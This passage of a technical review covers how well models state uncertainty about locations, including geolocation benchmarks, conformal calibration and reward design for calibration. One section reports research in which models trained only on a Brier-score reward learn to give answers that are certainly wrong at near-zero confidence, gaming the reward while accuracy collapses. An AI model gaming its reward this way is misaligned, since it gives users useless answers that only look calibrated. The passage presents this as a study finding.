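In the runs where the camera saw the object, all three versions of GPT-5.2 gave the robot a worse information gain than it would have had by ignoring the sentence. Naveen and colleagues conclude that the robot "would have been strictly better off ignoring language entirely", but only the version that wrote the whole mixture at once was worse by much more than the stated uncertainties.

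However, with GPT-5.2's help, the spot the robot considered most likely was less than half as far from the object as with the camera alone. With only the camera, the robot usually gave the object's true position slightly less probability than a uniform distribution would. With GPT-5.2, its probability fell below that level less often but was sometimes close to zero, which a logarithmic score penalizes heavily. A robot that goes straight to the most likely spot would have benefited from this help, but one that rules out improbable areas might never have found the object.

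In the ten runs where the camera never saw the object, all three versions of GPT-5.2 had a higher information gain than the camera alone. Ten runs are too few to compare the versions with one another. The Language Sensor Model did best in both groups, and its gain averaged 4.34 nats in three runs with a real four-legged robot.

### Checking a claimed location

In the driver's photo check from Zhang and Wang's GeoContext, a model judges whether a photo was taken within 150 metres of a named place. As noted earlier, 83.8% of wrong acceptances overall came with a confidence of 0.8 or more, but the five models differed greatly. In the table's false claims, the named place was between 150 metres and 6 km from the camera.

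| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Wrong acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100% |

A platform could catch most of Claude Opus 5's wrong acceptances by ignoring any acceptance with a confidence below 0.8, but this would hardly help with Gemini or the two Qwen models. Opus 5 had little influence on the overall 83.8%, because it accepted few false claims and the researchers asked it only about a third as many questions.

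Whether such confidence is justified depends on how many claims are false. If half were false, 73% of the claims Gemini accepted would be true, far below the 0.95 confidence it typically gave even when it was wrong. If one in twenty were false, 98% of the claims it accepted would be true. A model with no information about how honest drivers are can't be calibrated in both situations.

False claims were hardest to reject when they were close to the true position. Zhang and Wang's figures imply that Gemini accepted about 79% of claims that were 150–300 metres off, compared with about 19% of those that were 3–6 km off. When the researchers substituted a photo from another continent, the five models together accepted only 5% of the claims, which shows that they did use the photos, although Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 18%.

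#### "I took this near X"

In the other half of GeoContext, the user gives the model a true but vague hint, such as "I took this photo near Bastille", and asks where the photo was taken. The named place is 0.5 to 6 km from the true location. Unless the photo reveals more, a sensible distribution would be centred near the named place and wide enough to cover what people usually mean by "near".

The models gave single answers, and where the photo offered few clues, they often repeated the hint. At these sites, the typical error equaled the distance to the named place, except for the most distant hints, where it was 90% of that distance. The models repeated hints about equally often whether the named place was near or far, 27.4% of the time for the nearest group and 24.6% for the farthest. The name alone didn't show how far away the place was, which is a good reason to state a wide radius.

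The answer format partly hid this uncertainty. Models left the building unnamed in 43.6% of responses when the format allowed it, but in only 1.6% when it required a name.

Zhang and Wang also warned the models that the hint might be inaccurate. The models then repeated the hint less often, whether or not the photo was informative. The share of answers within 1 km rose only for informative photos, by about 4 percentage points, because with the other photos the models had nothing better than the hint to rely on. Asking three of the models to fill in a checklist of visual clues made no clear difference to accuracy.

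### Stated confidence about photos

For named regions, calibration can look fairly good. *TimeSpot* (2026) gives the expected calibration error of four vision-language models, all now old, when they identify the continent and country of a photo:

| Model | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 7.6 points | 12.5 points |
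| Llama 3.2 90B | 9.8 points | 14.2 points |

All four models were overconfident, and more so about countries than about continents. These figures don't measure how well the models would do with coordinates, which would require estimates of how far off an answer might be as well as whether it is right.

Location errors vary enormously in size. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o1 had the lowest mean error, 681 km. The models' mean errors were far above their medians because some guesses were completely wrong. A bell curve that fits the typical error would give almost no probability to these misses, as GPT-5.2's distributions did indoors. A mixture of that curve and a broad background distribution would handle them better.

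A model's stated confidence also may not reflect its reasoning about the particular photo. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this with problems that combine images and mathematics. They measured the confidence of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, just before and just after it wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and it showed no general tendency to fall.

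The model was more confident when all of its reasoning was hidden from it than when three-quarters was hidden. A version trained to give calibrated confidence was even less sensitive to changes in the content of its reasoning. If geolocation models behave the same way, one could write "this might also be Norway" and still report 90% confidence in Québec. As with the flat confidence discussed earlier, this problem could exist even when the average calibration error is low.

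### Turning random points into a density

Systems built for the task can avoid these problems by producing a distribution without describing it in words. Dufour and colleagues' best model produces one by learning to move random points on the globe towards the place where a photo was taken.

During training, the software picks a random point on the globe for each photo and moves the photo's true location part of the way towards that point along a great circle. A neural network learns to predict the direction and speed of this movement from the photo and the shifted point. To locate a new photo, the software starts from a random point and follows the learned movement backwards in small steps. About 16 steps are enough for good accuracy. Different starting points can lead to different places, so repeating the process produces an ensemble of locations.

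The same movement also gives the density at any place. Suppose we start with a patch of 1 square kilometre in Québec and follow the movement forwards, towards the random points, until the patch covers 1,000 square kilometres. The starting points are spread evenly over the Earth, so 1,000 square kilometres' worth of them lead back to that one square kilometre. The density there is therefore 1,000 times the uniform density. In symbols, the density *p*(*y*) at a place *y* is given by

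log *p*(*y*) = −log 4π + ∫ div *v*(*x*ₜ) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

Here *xₜ* is the path that starts at *y*, *v* is the velocity the network predicts, and div *v* is the rate at which neighbouring points spread apart. The first term is the logarithm of the uniform density.

#### How much better than uniform?

Dufour and colleagues compared this model with two simpler ones on three kinds of photos. One simpler model outputs a single von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a round bell curve on a sphere. The other outputs a weighted mixture of three such distributions. The table shows the models' log scores converted to bits gained over a uniform forecast. Each extra bit means twice the density at the true location.

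| Model | Street-level photos | Flickr photos | Animal photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single peak | −26.7 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| Mixture of three peaks | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Moving points on the sphere | 8.2 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

A forecaster would gain 8.2 bits by always naming a region the size of Libya that contained the photo's location and spreading the probability evenly over it. The equivalent region is about the size of Texas for the animal photos and Kuwait for the Flickr photos.

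The uniform forecast is an easy baseline to beat, and Dufour and colleagues did not include a harder one, such as a map of where each kind of photo usually comes from.

Some of the gain on Flickr photos might also come from memorizing photos seen in training. Wei and colleagues warn that the earlier models' Flickr training data had not been checked for photos from a related test, and they removed the test photos from their own version.

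#### How can a decent guesser do worse than uniform?

On street-level photos, the single-peak model named the right country 52.7% of the time, yet its log score was nearly 27 bits worse than a uniform forecast's. If such a model always stated a standard deviation of about 640 km, a perfect guess would gain 7.6 bits over uniform, but a guess on the wrong continent, 8,000 km away, would lose about 92 bits, enough to cancel out the gains from 12 perfect guesses.

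The loss may look larger than it really was if the researchers' software followed their printed formula, which mixes bits and nats.

The mixture, by contrast, made worse single guesses on street-level photos but had a better log score. Its mean error was 5,662 km, compared with 2,439 km for the single-peak model, while its log score was about 30 bits better. Anyone choosing between the two by distance would have picked the model with the worse distributions. Even so, most of the mixture's predictions collapsed to a single peak.

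#### The price of a better guess

The guidance scale, the setting that strengthens the photo's influence, creates the same conflict within one model. At each step, the network predicts the movement twice, once with the photo and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

In a separate comparison on street-level photos, guidance raised the GeoGuessr-style score from 3,486 to 3,747 points out of 5,000, but the log score fell from 9 bits better than uniform to about 96 bits worse. Without guidance, each answer is a random draw from the distribution, which lowers accuracy for the same reason that naming the three towns at random did. Guidance pulls the draws towards the highest peak but makes the density elsewhere far too low.

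#### What these scores leave open

A good log score doesn't prove that the distributions are calibrated, and Dufour and colleagues do not report how often their model's regions contain the true place. They report precision, recall, density and coverage, but these measures pool the predictions for all photos and compare them with all the true locations, so a model that ignored each photo and drew from a map of where photos usually come from would score well. "Coverage" here means the share of true locations that have a predicted location nearby, which differs from the meaning used earlier.

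They also measure how precisely each photo can be located, using the entropy of its predicted distribution. This entropy is the log score to expect if the predicted distribution is correct. For a calibrated model, average entropy equals the average log score, so comparing the two would be an easy test for overconfidence.

### Have newer systems improved the distributions?

Several later systems build on the method of moving points on the sphere. For example, *Towards Generative Location Awareness for Disaster Response* (2025) adapts it to locating images after disasters.

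Wei and colleagues' model, DIG, also starts from random noise, but it generates a long list of numbers describing a place, not the place's coordinates. Places that look alike have similar lists, even on different continents, and a second network converts the lists into coordinates. On street-level photos, versions of DIG named the right city 18–25% of the time, compared with 5.4% for Dufour and colleagues' model and 11.0% for LocDiff, another generative system from 2025.

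These comparisons use only single guesses. DIG's samples could still form an ensemble, but its log score would not be comparable with those above because the density would be over lists of numbers rather than the Earth's surface.

*GeoFlow* (Abu Lehyeh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more local problem, finding a street-level camera's position on a satellite image. The system scatters many random guesses over the image. For each guess, a network predicts the distance and direction to the camera, with an uncertainty for each. The system then moves the guess accordingly. After several rounds, it gives the average of the guesses as its answer.

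Abu Lehyeh and colleagues suggest that agreement among the guesses indicates confidence. But the guesses all rely on the same reading of the same two images, so they can agree on a wrong position, much as 100 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash did for the monument in Innsbruck. If the guesses cluster in two places, their average may be a position to which the network assigns a low probability.

Other new systems don't produce a distribution. In *GeoMetric*, Cui, Shi and colleagues (2026) find similar photos in a database of about 4.1 million and ask a language model to use them to choose one pair of coordinates. They score the answers with the usual distance thresholds. The list of similar photos contains some information about the possible places, but the final answer leaves it out.

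### Should a robot trust a matched photo?

In place recognition, a related task, a robot or car compares its camera image with a database of photos taken at known positions. The main uncertainty is whether the best match is correct, which usually means the photo was taken within 25 metres of the robot or car.

*KappaPlace* (Yanko and Shavit, 2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to existing systems that turn each image into a list of numbers, which corresponds to a point on a high-dimensional sphere. It predicts a concentration for each image, as in a von Mises–Fisher distribution. The confidence in a match is the product of the two images' concentrations and their similarity. The distribution describes how an image compares with other images of the same place, not where on Earth the camera might be, so a sharp photo of a building could have a high concentration even if an identical building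 stands across town.

The estimates do vary with image quality. The predicted concentration fell consistently as the researchers blurred photos more strongly, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.88 on four datasets.

On those datasets, KappaPlace added to one standard system also had a much lower calibration error than earlier methods, 0.04–0.08 compared with 0.16–0.28 for the next best. Yanko and Shavit point out that this error, "ECE@K", differs from ordinary calibration error. It sorts the images into groups by confidence and compares their success rates with targets, which are 100% for the most confident group and 0% for the least confident. A low value therefore doesn't mean that matches with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. On AmsterTime, a dataset with long-term changes in appearance, KappaPlace had an error of 0.43, twice that of using the distance between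 the two images' lists of numbers.

A more practical test is to reject the 20% of images with the lowest confidence and see how much the success rate improves for the rest. The table gives the improvement in percentage points. The difficult tests used night scenes and partly blocked views.

| Basis for confidence | Standard tests | Difficult tests |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the images' lists of numbers | 7.4 | 3.2 |
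| Spread of the best matches on the map (SUE) | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| KappaPlace, added to an existing system | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| KappaPlace, trained together with the system | 4.7 | 6.7 |

SUE fits a bell curve to the positions of the best-matching photos, so it comes closest to a predictive distribution over places. It did best on the standard tests, while KappaPlace did best on the difficult ones. The locations of a blurred night photo and a clear photo of a common type of street are uncertain for different reasons, so combining the two methods might work better than using either one.

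### Has anyone used the energy score?

No published study appears to have used the energy score to evaluate a language model's distributions over places on Earth. Mioduski's test on colonial land grants includes 95% confidence intervals, but these describe the uncertainty in a model's average error over 43 grants, not the model's uncertainty about where any particular grant was.

The energy score is already in use for other kinds of positions. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (2021) applies it to systems that draw boxes around objects in images and predict a distribution for each box's position.

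The closest example with geographic locations is *MoveBench*, a benchmark for forecasting wild animals' movements. It contains 2.6 million recorded positions from 110 species and compares four families of methods. The methods predicted the later movements of animals in their training data better than the movements of new animals, and deep learning did not consistently outperform simpler approaches.

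The same kind of test would work for photos. For each photo, researchers could ask a language model for the location 50 times in separate conversations and draw 50 locations from a purpose-built system such as Dufour and colleagues'. They could then compare the two by computing the fair energy score for both with chord distance.

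## Can miscalibration be corrected or trained away?

We can improve a model's stated uncertainty by adjusting its answers or by retraining it. Adjusting the answers takes little compute and can guarantee the right coverage on average. Only retraining can teach the model which photos are hard, though the results depend heavily on what the loss or reward measures.

### Rescaling by a single factor

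The simplest correction multiplies every stated standard deviation by the same number, *c*, which we fit on cases with known answers. For a bell curve in *k* dimensions, the average log score after rescaling is

*k* log *c* + ANEES/(2*c*²) + a constant,

where the ANEES is the average squared error relative to the stated spread. This is lowest when *c*² = ANEES/*k*. If the ANEES on a map is 8 instead of 2, we should double every standard deviation.

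A few enormous errors can distort this factor. Suppose 99 photos have an average squared error of 2, as they should, and one photo has a squared error of 1,000. The ANEES is then about 12 and the factor is 2.4, so the 90% discs for the other 99 photos will contain nearly every true location. Rescaling GPT-5.2's distributions for objects in rooms similarly made its typical answers too cautious.

When a model gives a list of candidates, the probabilities may need correcting more than the widths. Epstein and colleagues adjust the probabilities with a temperature, as in sampling, and choose the temperature that gives the best interval scores on separate questions. In the three-town example, a temperature of 2 would change overconfident probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. A town that the model left out would still have a probability of zero at any temperature.

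### Conformal prediction for discs

Conformal prediction replaces the average with a rank, so one enormous error hardly matters. For 90% discs, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 photos with known locations and ask the model for a centre and a 90% radius for each.
2. Divide each error by the radius the model stated for that photo. A ratio above 1 means that the true place is outside the disc.
3. Sort the ratios and find the 90th smallest.
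4. Multiply all future radii by that ratio.

If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.3, a stated radius of 100 km becomes 230 km.

This works because, if a new photo comes from the same source as the other 99, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 ratios. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original ratios. This holds even if the errors aren't bell-shaped or the model is poor. In general, with *n* photos and a target of 1 − *α*, we use the ratio with rank (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. A 90% target needs at least 9 photos, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

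For single numbers, Epstein and colleagues measure how far each true answer lies outside the stated interval, take the distance at the appropriate rank, and extend both ends of every new interval by that amount. Adding a fixed distance would work badly for photos, because a 200 km correction that might suit a photo of a beach would also apply to one of the Eiffel Tower. Dividing each error by the stated radius makes the correction proportional to the radius, which preserves the model's distinction between the two photos.

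#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration photos. With any one set of 99 photos, coverage on future photos will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with a set of 999, by about 1 point.

The conformal coverage guarantee is also an average over all kinds of photos. Suppose a model's 90% radii are right for half of the photos and four times too small for the rest. With bell-shaped errors, conformal calibration would multiply every radius by about 3.3. The corrected discs would contain nearly every true location in the first half but only 80% in the second. As Remy and colleagues note, no method can guarantee the right coverage for every case without assumptions about the data.

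We can get closer by finding a separate factor for each group of photos, such as those with a stated radius below 10 km. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, but also needs its own calibration photos.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. Suppose we calibrate on street-level photos and then use the model on holiday photos, where its errors are twice as large relative to its stated radii. The 90% discs will then contain only about 44% of the true locations.

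#### Several peaks and three dimensions

Enlarging a disc doesn't help it represent several peaks. If the model provides a density, we can instead calibrate its highest-density regions, which can consist of separate areas. For each calibration photo, we record the share of the model's probability that lies where the density is higher than at the true location. If the 90th smallest of 99 such shares is 0.97, we use the model's 97% region for every future photo, which gives the same guarantee as enlarging the disc.

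These regions become too large to be useful if the model often gives the true location almost no probability. GPT-5.2's list of candidate objects omitted the right one about a fifth of the time, so a region that contains the object 90% of the time must include places away from all the listed candidates and could cover most of the room.

Conformal regions can be practical for positions in three dimensions. They need no more calibration cases than in lower dimensions, because each case still contributes one ratio. Their size does grow quickly, since doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight.

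It also helps to match the region's shape to the uncertainty. Suppose the uncertainty about the position of an object on a table has a standard deviation of 40 cm in each horizontal direction and 5 cm vertically. A ball that holds 90% of the probability has a volume of about 2.7 cubic metres, while an ellipsoid with the right proportions has a volume of only about 0.5. To calibrate the ellipsoid, we rank errors by their squared size relative to the stated covariance matrix instead of by distance.

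Conformal prediction works in three dimensions, and also on a globe if we measure errors by great-circle distance, although a radius of 20,015 km covers the whole globe. In practice, the size of the prediction regions depends on how accurate the model is and how well it distinguishes easy cases from hard ones.

### Training on the digits of a number

Language models already train on a proper score when they learn to write numbers. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct tokens. If every number has a fixed digit count, this sum is the log score for the whole number. Training a model to write a latitude and then a longitude therefore rewards accurate probabilities for the pair.

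Many records are less precise than this training assumes. Yan and colleagues (November 2026) extend it to records that give only a range or a bound. If *A* is the set of values that fit the record, their loss is

−log Σ *p*(*k*), summed over every *k* in *A*.

If a record says only that a latitude is between 44.0° and 44.9°, the loss trains the model to write "44" and does not constrain the next digit. For other ranges, the digit tree described earlier gives the range's total probability without listing every value.

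The researchers tested this on 8,000 artificial examples whose true distributions had two components. In one version, only about a tenth of the training records were precise. The table shows how much worse each method's expected CRPS was than a perfect forecaster's.

| How the model used imprecise records | Excess CRPS |
|---|---|
| Trained on the whole range | 0.0070 |
| Discarded them | 0.0159 |
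| Replaced each with a single value, such as the midpoint | 0.0292 |

When all the records were precise, the excess was 0.0038. In real measurements of how strongly molecules block a heart channel, about 30% of the training records gave only a bound. Using those records instead of discarding them improved the average log score by 0.41 nats, but worsened it by 0.07 nats on the test records with exact values.

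The method would need to change for maps. If the model writes the whole latitude first, each latitude in a range has its own set of longitude probabilities, and we would have to add them up. Alternating the digits of the two coordinates would avoid this for records rounded to a grid cell, because every point in the cell would start with the same digits.

#### Is the CRPS a better loss?

Yan and colleagues also trained models on the CRPS directly. For each example, they picked two of the 9,999 possible thresholds at random. At each threshold, they penalised the squared difference between the model's probability that the value was at or below the threshold and the correct answer (1 if it was, 0 if it wasn't). With suitable weights, this penalty equals the full CRPS on average.

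Training with ordinary cross-entropy nevertheless produced a better CRPS on test data than training with CRPS, 0.2165 compared with 0.2197. The scores differ by only 1.5%, but their excess over a perfect forecaster's score differs proportionally more, at 0.0034 for cross-entropy and 0.0058 for CRPS training.

Both losses are strictly proper, so they ultimately favour the same distribution, but cross-entropy uses all the digits of every answer, while CRPS training checks only two thresholds at a time. Cross-entropy reached its best validation results after about 800 updates, and CRPS after about 2,000. Continuing for the full 2,250 updates did not improve these results, so stopping at the right time is important.

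### Training from samples alone

Models that produce samples but no density can train on the energy score instead of the log score. With two samples, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a true position *y*, the loss is

½(‖*x*₁ − *y*‖ + ‖*x*₂ − *y*‖ − ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖).

*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) uses a loss of this form, with weighted distances, to fine-tune a weather model. *ESP* (2026) uses the energy score to train a system that generates actions, and *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses it for a language model that predicts continuous vectors instead of tokens. A geolocation model that produces points on the globe could use the same loss with chord distance.

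A strictly proper score doesn't guarantee that training will find the true distribution. Remy and colleagues (November 2026) point out that training uses small batches of data and can stop early or settle on a poor solution. They therefore add a loss that measures coverage directly.

#### A loss for wrong coverage

The loss builds on the earlier reference-point test, which records the share of the model's samples that are closer to the reference point than the truth is. The loss takes the squared difference between the cumulative curve of these shares and the curve that evenly spread shares would give, sums it over all levels, and averages the result over many rules for choosing reference points.

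A single rule can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the cases are of type 1 and half of type 2, and we check how often the share is at most 0.5. A calibrated model would give 50% for each type. A faulty model might give these results:

| Reference points | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Rule B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Rule A for type 1, rule B for type 2 | 70% | 40% | 55% |

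Only the combined rule reveals the fault. Remy and colleagues create such rules by randomly splitting the cases into two groups and shifting the reference points differently in each. They prove that, under mild conditions, the loss is zero only if the model's distribution is correct for almost every input. An earlier coverage loss, based on highest-density regions, lacks this property because it can also be zero for a distribution that ignores the input, such as the population map.

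The researchers tested their coverage loss on three tasks that involve reconstructing images from indirect measurements. The original models were all strongly overconfident, scoring between 0.51 and 0.61 on Mira, an independent measure for which the ideal is about 0.67. Further training with the coverage loss was the only method that brought the score within the range expected of a calibrated model on all three tasks. When reconstructing an object from scattered waves, the model trained with the coverage loss scored 0.68, compared with 0.53 for training with the energy score.

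But the average gap between observed and intended coverage on that task was still 0.28, where the worst possible value is 0.5. The best proper score left a gap of 0.35. Whether a model counts as calibrated therefore depends on the test, even after training designed for calibration.

The method may help less with positions on a map than with images that have thousands of pixels. On four problems with few unknowns, ordinary training already produced nearly calibrated estimates. One method was significantly better than the others in only two of 48 comparisons.

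### Rewarding several answers together

Language models that reason before answering are harder to train this way, because their answers are sampled text. Developers often use reinforcement learning instead. The model tries several answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards.

*Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with rewards based on the great-circle distance between its coordinates and the true ones. If each answer is rewarded separately, the model maximises its average reward by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. In the three-town example, it would give the same point in open country every time, so its answers would no longer show any uncertainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the general point that maximising average reward can concentrate a model's probability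 on single outputs.

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's 12 answers to each question as a group. The group's reward is the negative of its CRPS. Each answer's credit is the group's reward minus the reward the group would get without that answer.

Suppose the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error ranks 8 last. Under the group reward, 4 and 8 each get 0.36 while 3 gets only 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the truth and 3 adds little to what 4 already provides.

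Park and colleagues used a group reward to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. Across five datasets, the coverage of its 90% intervals was off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 points after training on squared error. The group reward also made the averaged answers more accurate.

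However, the researchers rescaled the spread of every model's answers before measuring coverage, so these figures don't show how well calibrated the raw answers were. Another measurement suggests the raw answers were still too close together. On the program-speed task, the 12 answers fell on both sides of the truth for 53.6% of questions, up from 37.7% with the squared-error reward. If the answers and the truth came from the same distribution, this would happen about 85% of the time, because the truth would be the lowest or highest of the 13 values two times in 13.

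The reward contributes slightly to the overconfidence. Park and colleagues use the plain CRPS, which for 12 samples from a bell curve favours a standard deviation about 15% too small. The fair CRPS would remove that bias. To train a geolocation model, we could replace the differences between numbers with chord distances, which would turn the group's score into an energy score.

### Rewarding a stated distribution

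Training can also reward a model for the distribution it writes out. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster one program would run than another. The model gives a probability for each of eight ranges of speed-up, ordered from slowest to fastest. It earns one point if the range it gave the highest probability is correct, plus up to one more for a good Brier score or CRPS.

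The Brier reward reduced the expected calibration error from 44 to about 34 percentage points, while the CRPS reward reduced it by only 2.5 points, even though the CRPS gives credit for near misses. The Brier-trained model also seemed better at picking out the fastest programs, but that difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the original model.

The scale of the rewards may explain part of the result. Khan and colleagues divide the CRPS by seven, so when the model is undecided between two neighbouring ranges, reporting that uncertainty honestly raises its reward only a seventh as much as it does under the Brier score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the CRPS is a worse reward in general. Giving the CRPS more weight would help test whether the scale matters.

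#### A perfect score for knowing nothing

Some rewards assess only a model's confidence in its own answer. Under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. For example, a geolocation model could answer "the South Pole" with 0% confidence for every street photo.

Models trained only for calibration can learn to give wrong answers with almost no confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a test in which a model originally answered 11.4% of questions correctly, with a calibration error of 45 points. Training with only the Brier score cut the calibration error to 0.6 points, but accuracy fell to 0.13%. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy to 21.3%, but the calibration error was still high, at 49 points.

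*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) solves this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model honestly reports *p*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

The model therefore scores best when it chooses the answer most likely to be correct and states its confidence honestly. An energy score for the whole distribution also avoids the problem, because a model that put all its probability on the South Pole would receive a penalty of thousands of kilometres for almost every photo.

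### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Training with a proper score rewards accurate uncertainty estimates only on the training cases, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the speed of programs will be calibrated about photos. Park, Khan and Yan and their colleagues all tested their models on the same kinds of data they had used for training, so their results don't show whether calibration carries over to other kinds.

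Remy and colleagues found that the improvement from coverage training can depend on how many steps a model takes to turn noise into an image. They used 20 steps during coverage training. On medical scans, the trained model was worse calibrated with 100 or 500 steps than the model without coverage training. The researchers suggest that the training had partly compensated for errors specific to the 20-step version. On the other two tasks, the improvement persisted when the number of steps changed.

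A good test for positions would be to train a model on street-level photos, then measure its coverage on animal photos or written descriptions before any rescaling. Comparing that coverage with the coverage from a single rescaling factor fitted on the street-level photos would show whether the model had learned more than to be less confident overall.

#### Does the model learn only a generic spread?

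More fundamentally, Yang and colleagues object that a model could achieve a low calibration error by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking its reasoning about the particular case.

Their tests on problems that combine images and mathematics give some support to this. They replaced the model's description of an image with a substantially different one and compared its confidence before and after. The confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases for the original model and in 82–90% for a version trained for calibration. When they replaced the reasoning instead, it barely changed in 18–23% of cases for the original model and in 34–48% for the trained version.

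These results don't show that the model fails to use the information it has. It still had the image as input, so it might have estimated the difficulty directly from the image instead of relying on the written description. The trained version's confidence also changed more often when its output expressed doubt, although it didn't consistently fall.

A proper score rewards a model for going beyond a generic spread, just as the disc score improved when easy and hard storms had separate circles.

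There is also evidence that training can make uncertainty vary appropriately from case to case. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the spread of answers matched the size of the errors most closely after training with the group reward. Rewarding varied answers alone did not produce the same gains in accuracy. Khan and colleagues measured how consistently errors fell as confidence rose, on a scale where 0 is ideal. Their original model scored 0.22. Training only for correct answers worsened this to 0.52, while adding the Brier score improved it to 0.05.

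For geolocation, we could test this by hiding clues. If a road sign is the main evidence that a photo comes from Québec, covering it should widen the model's distribution or bring back the Scandinavian peak. A model that has learned only how uncertain to be about forest tracks in general would give much the same spread with or without the sign.
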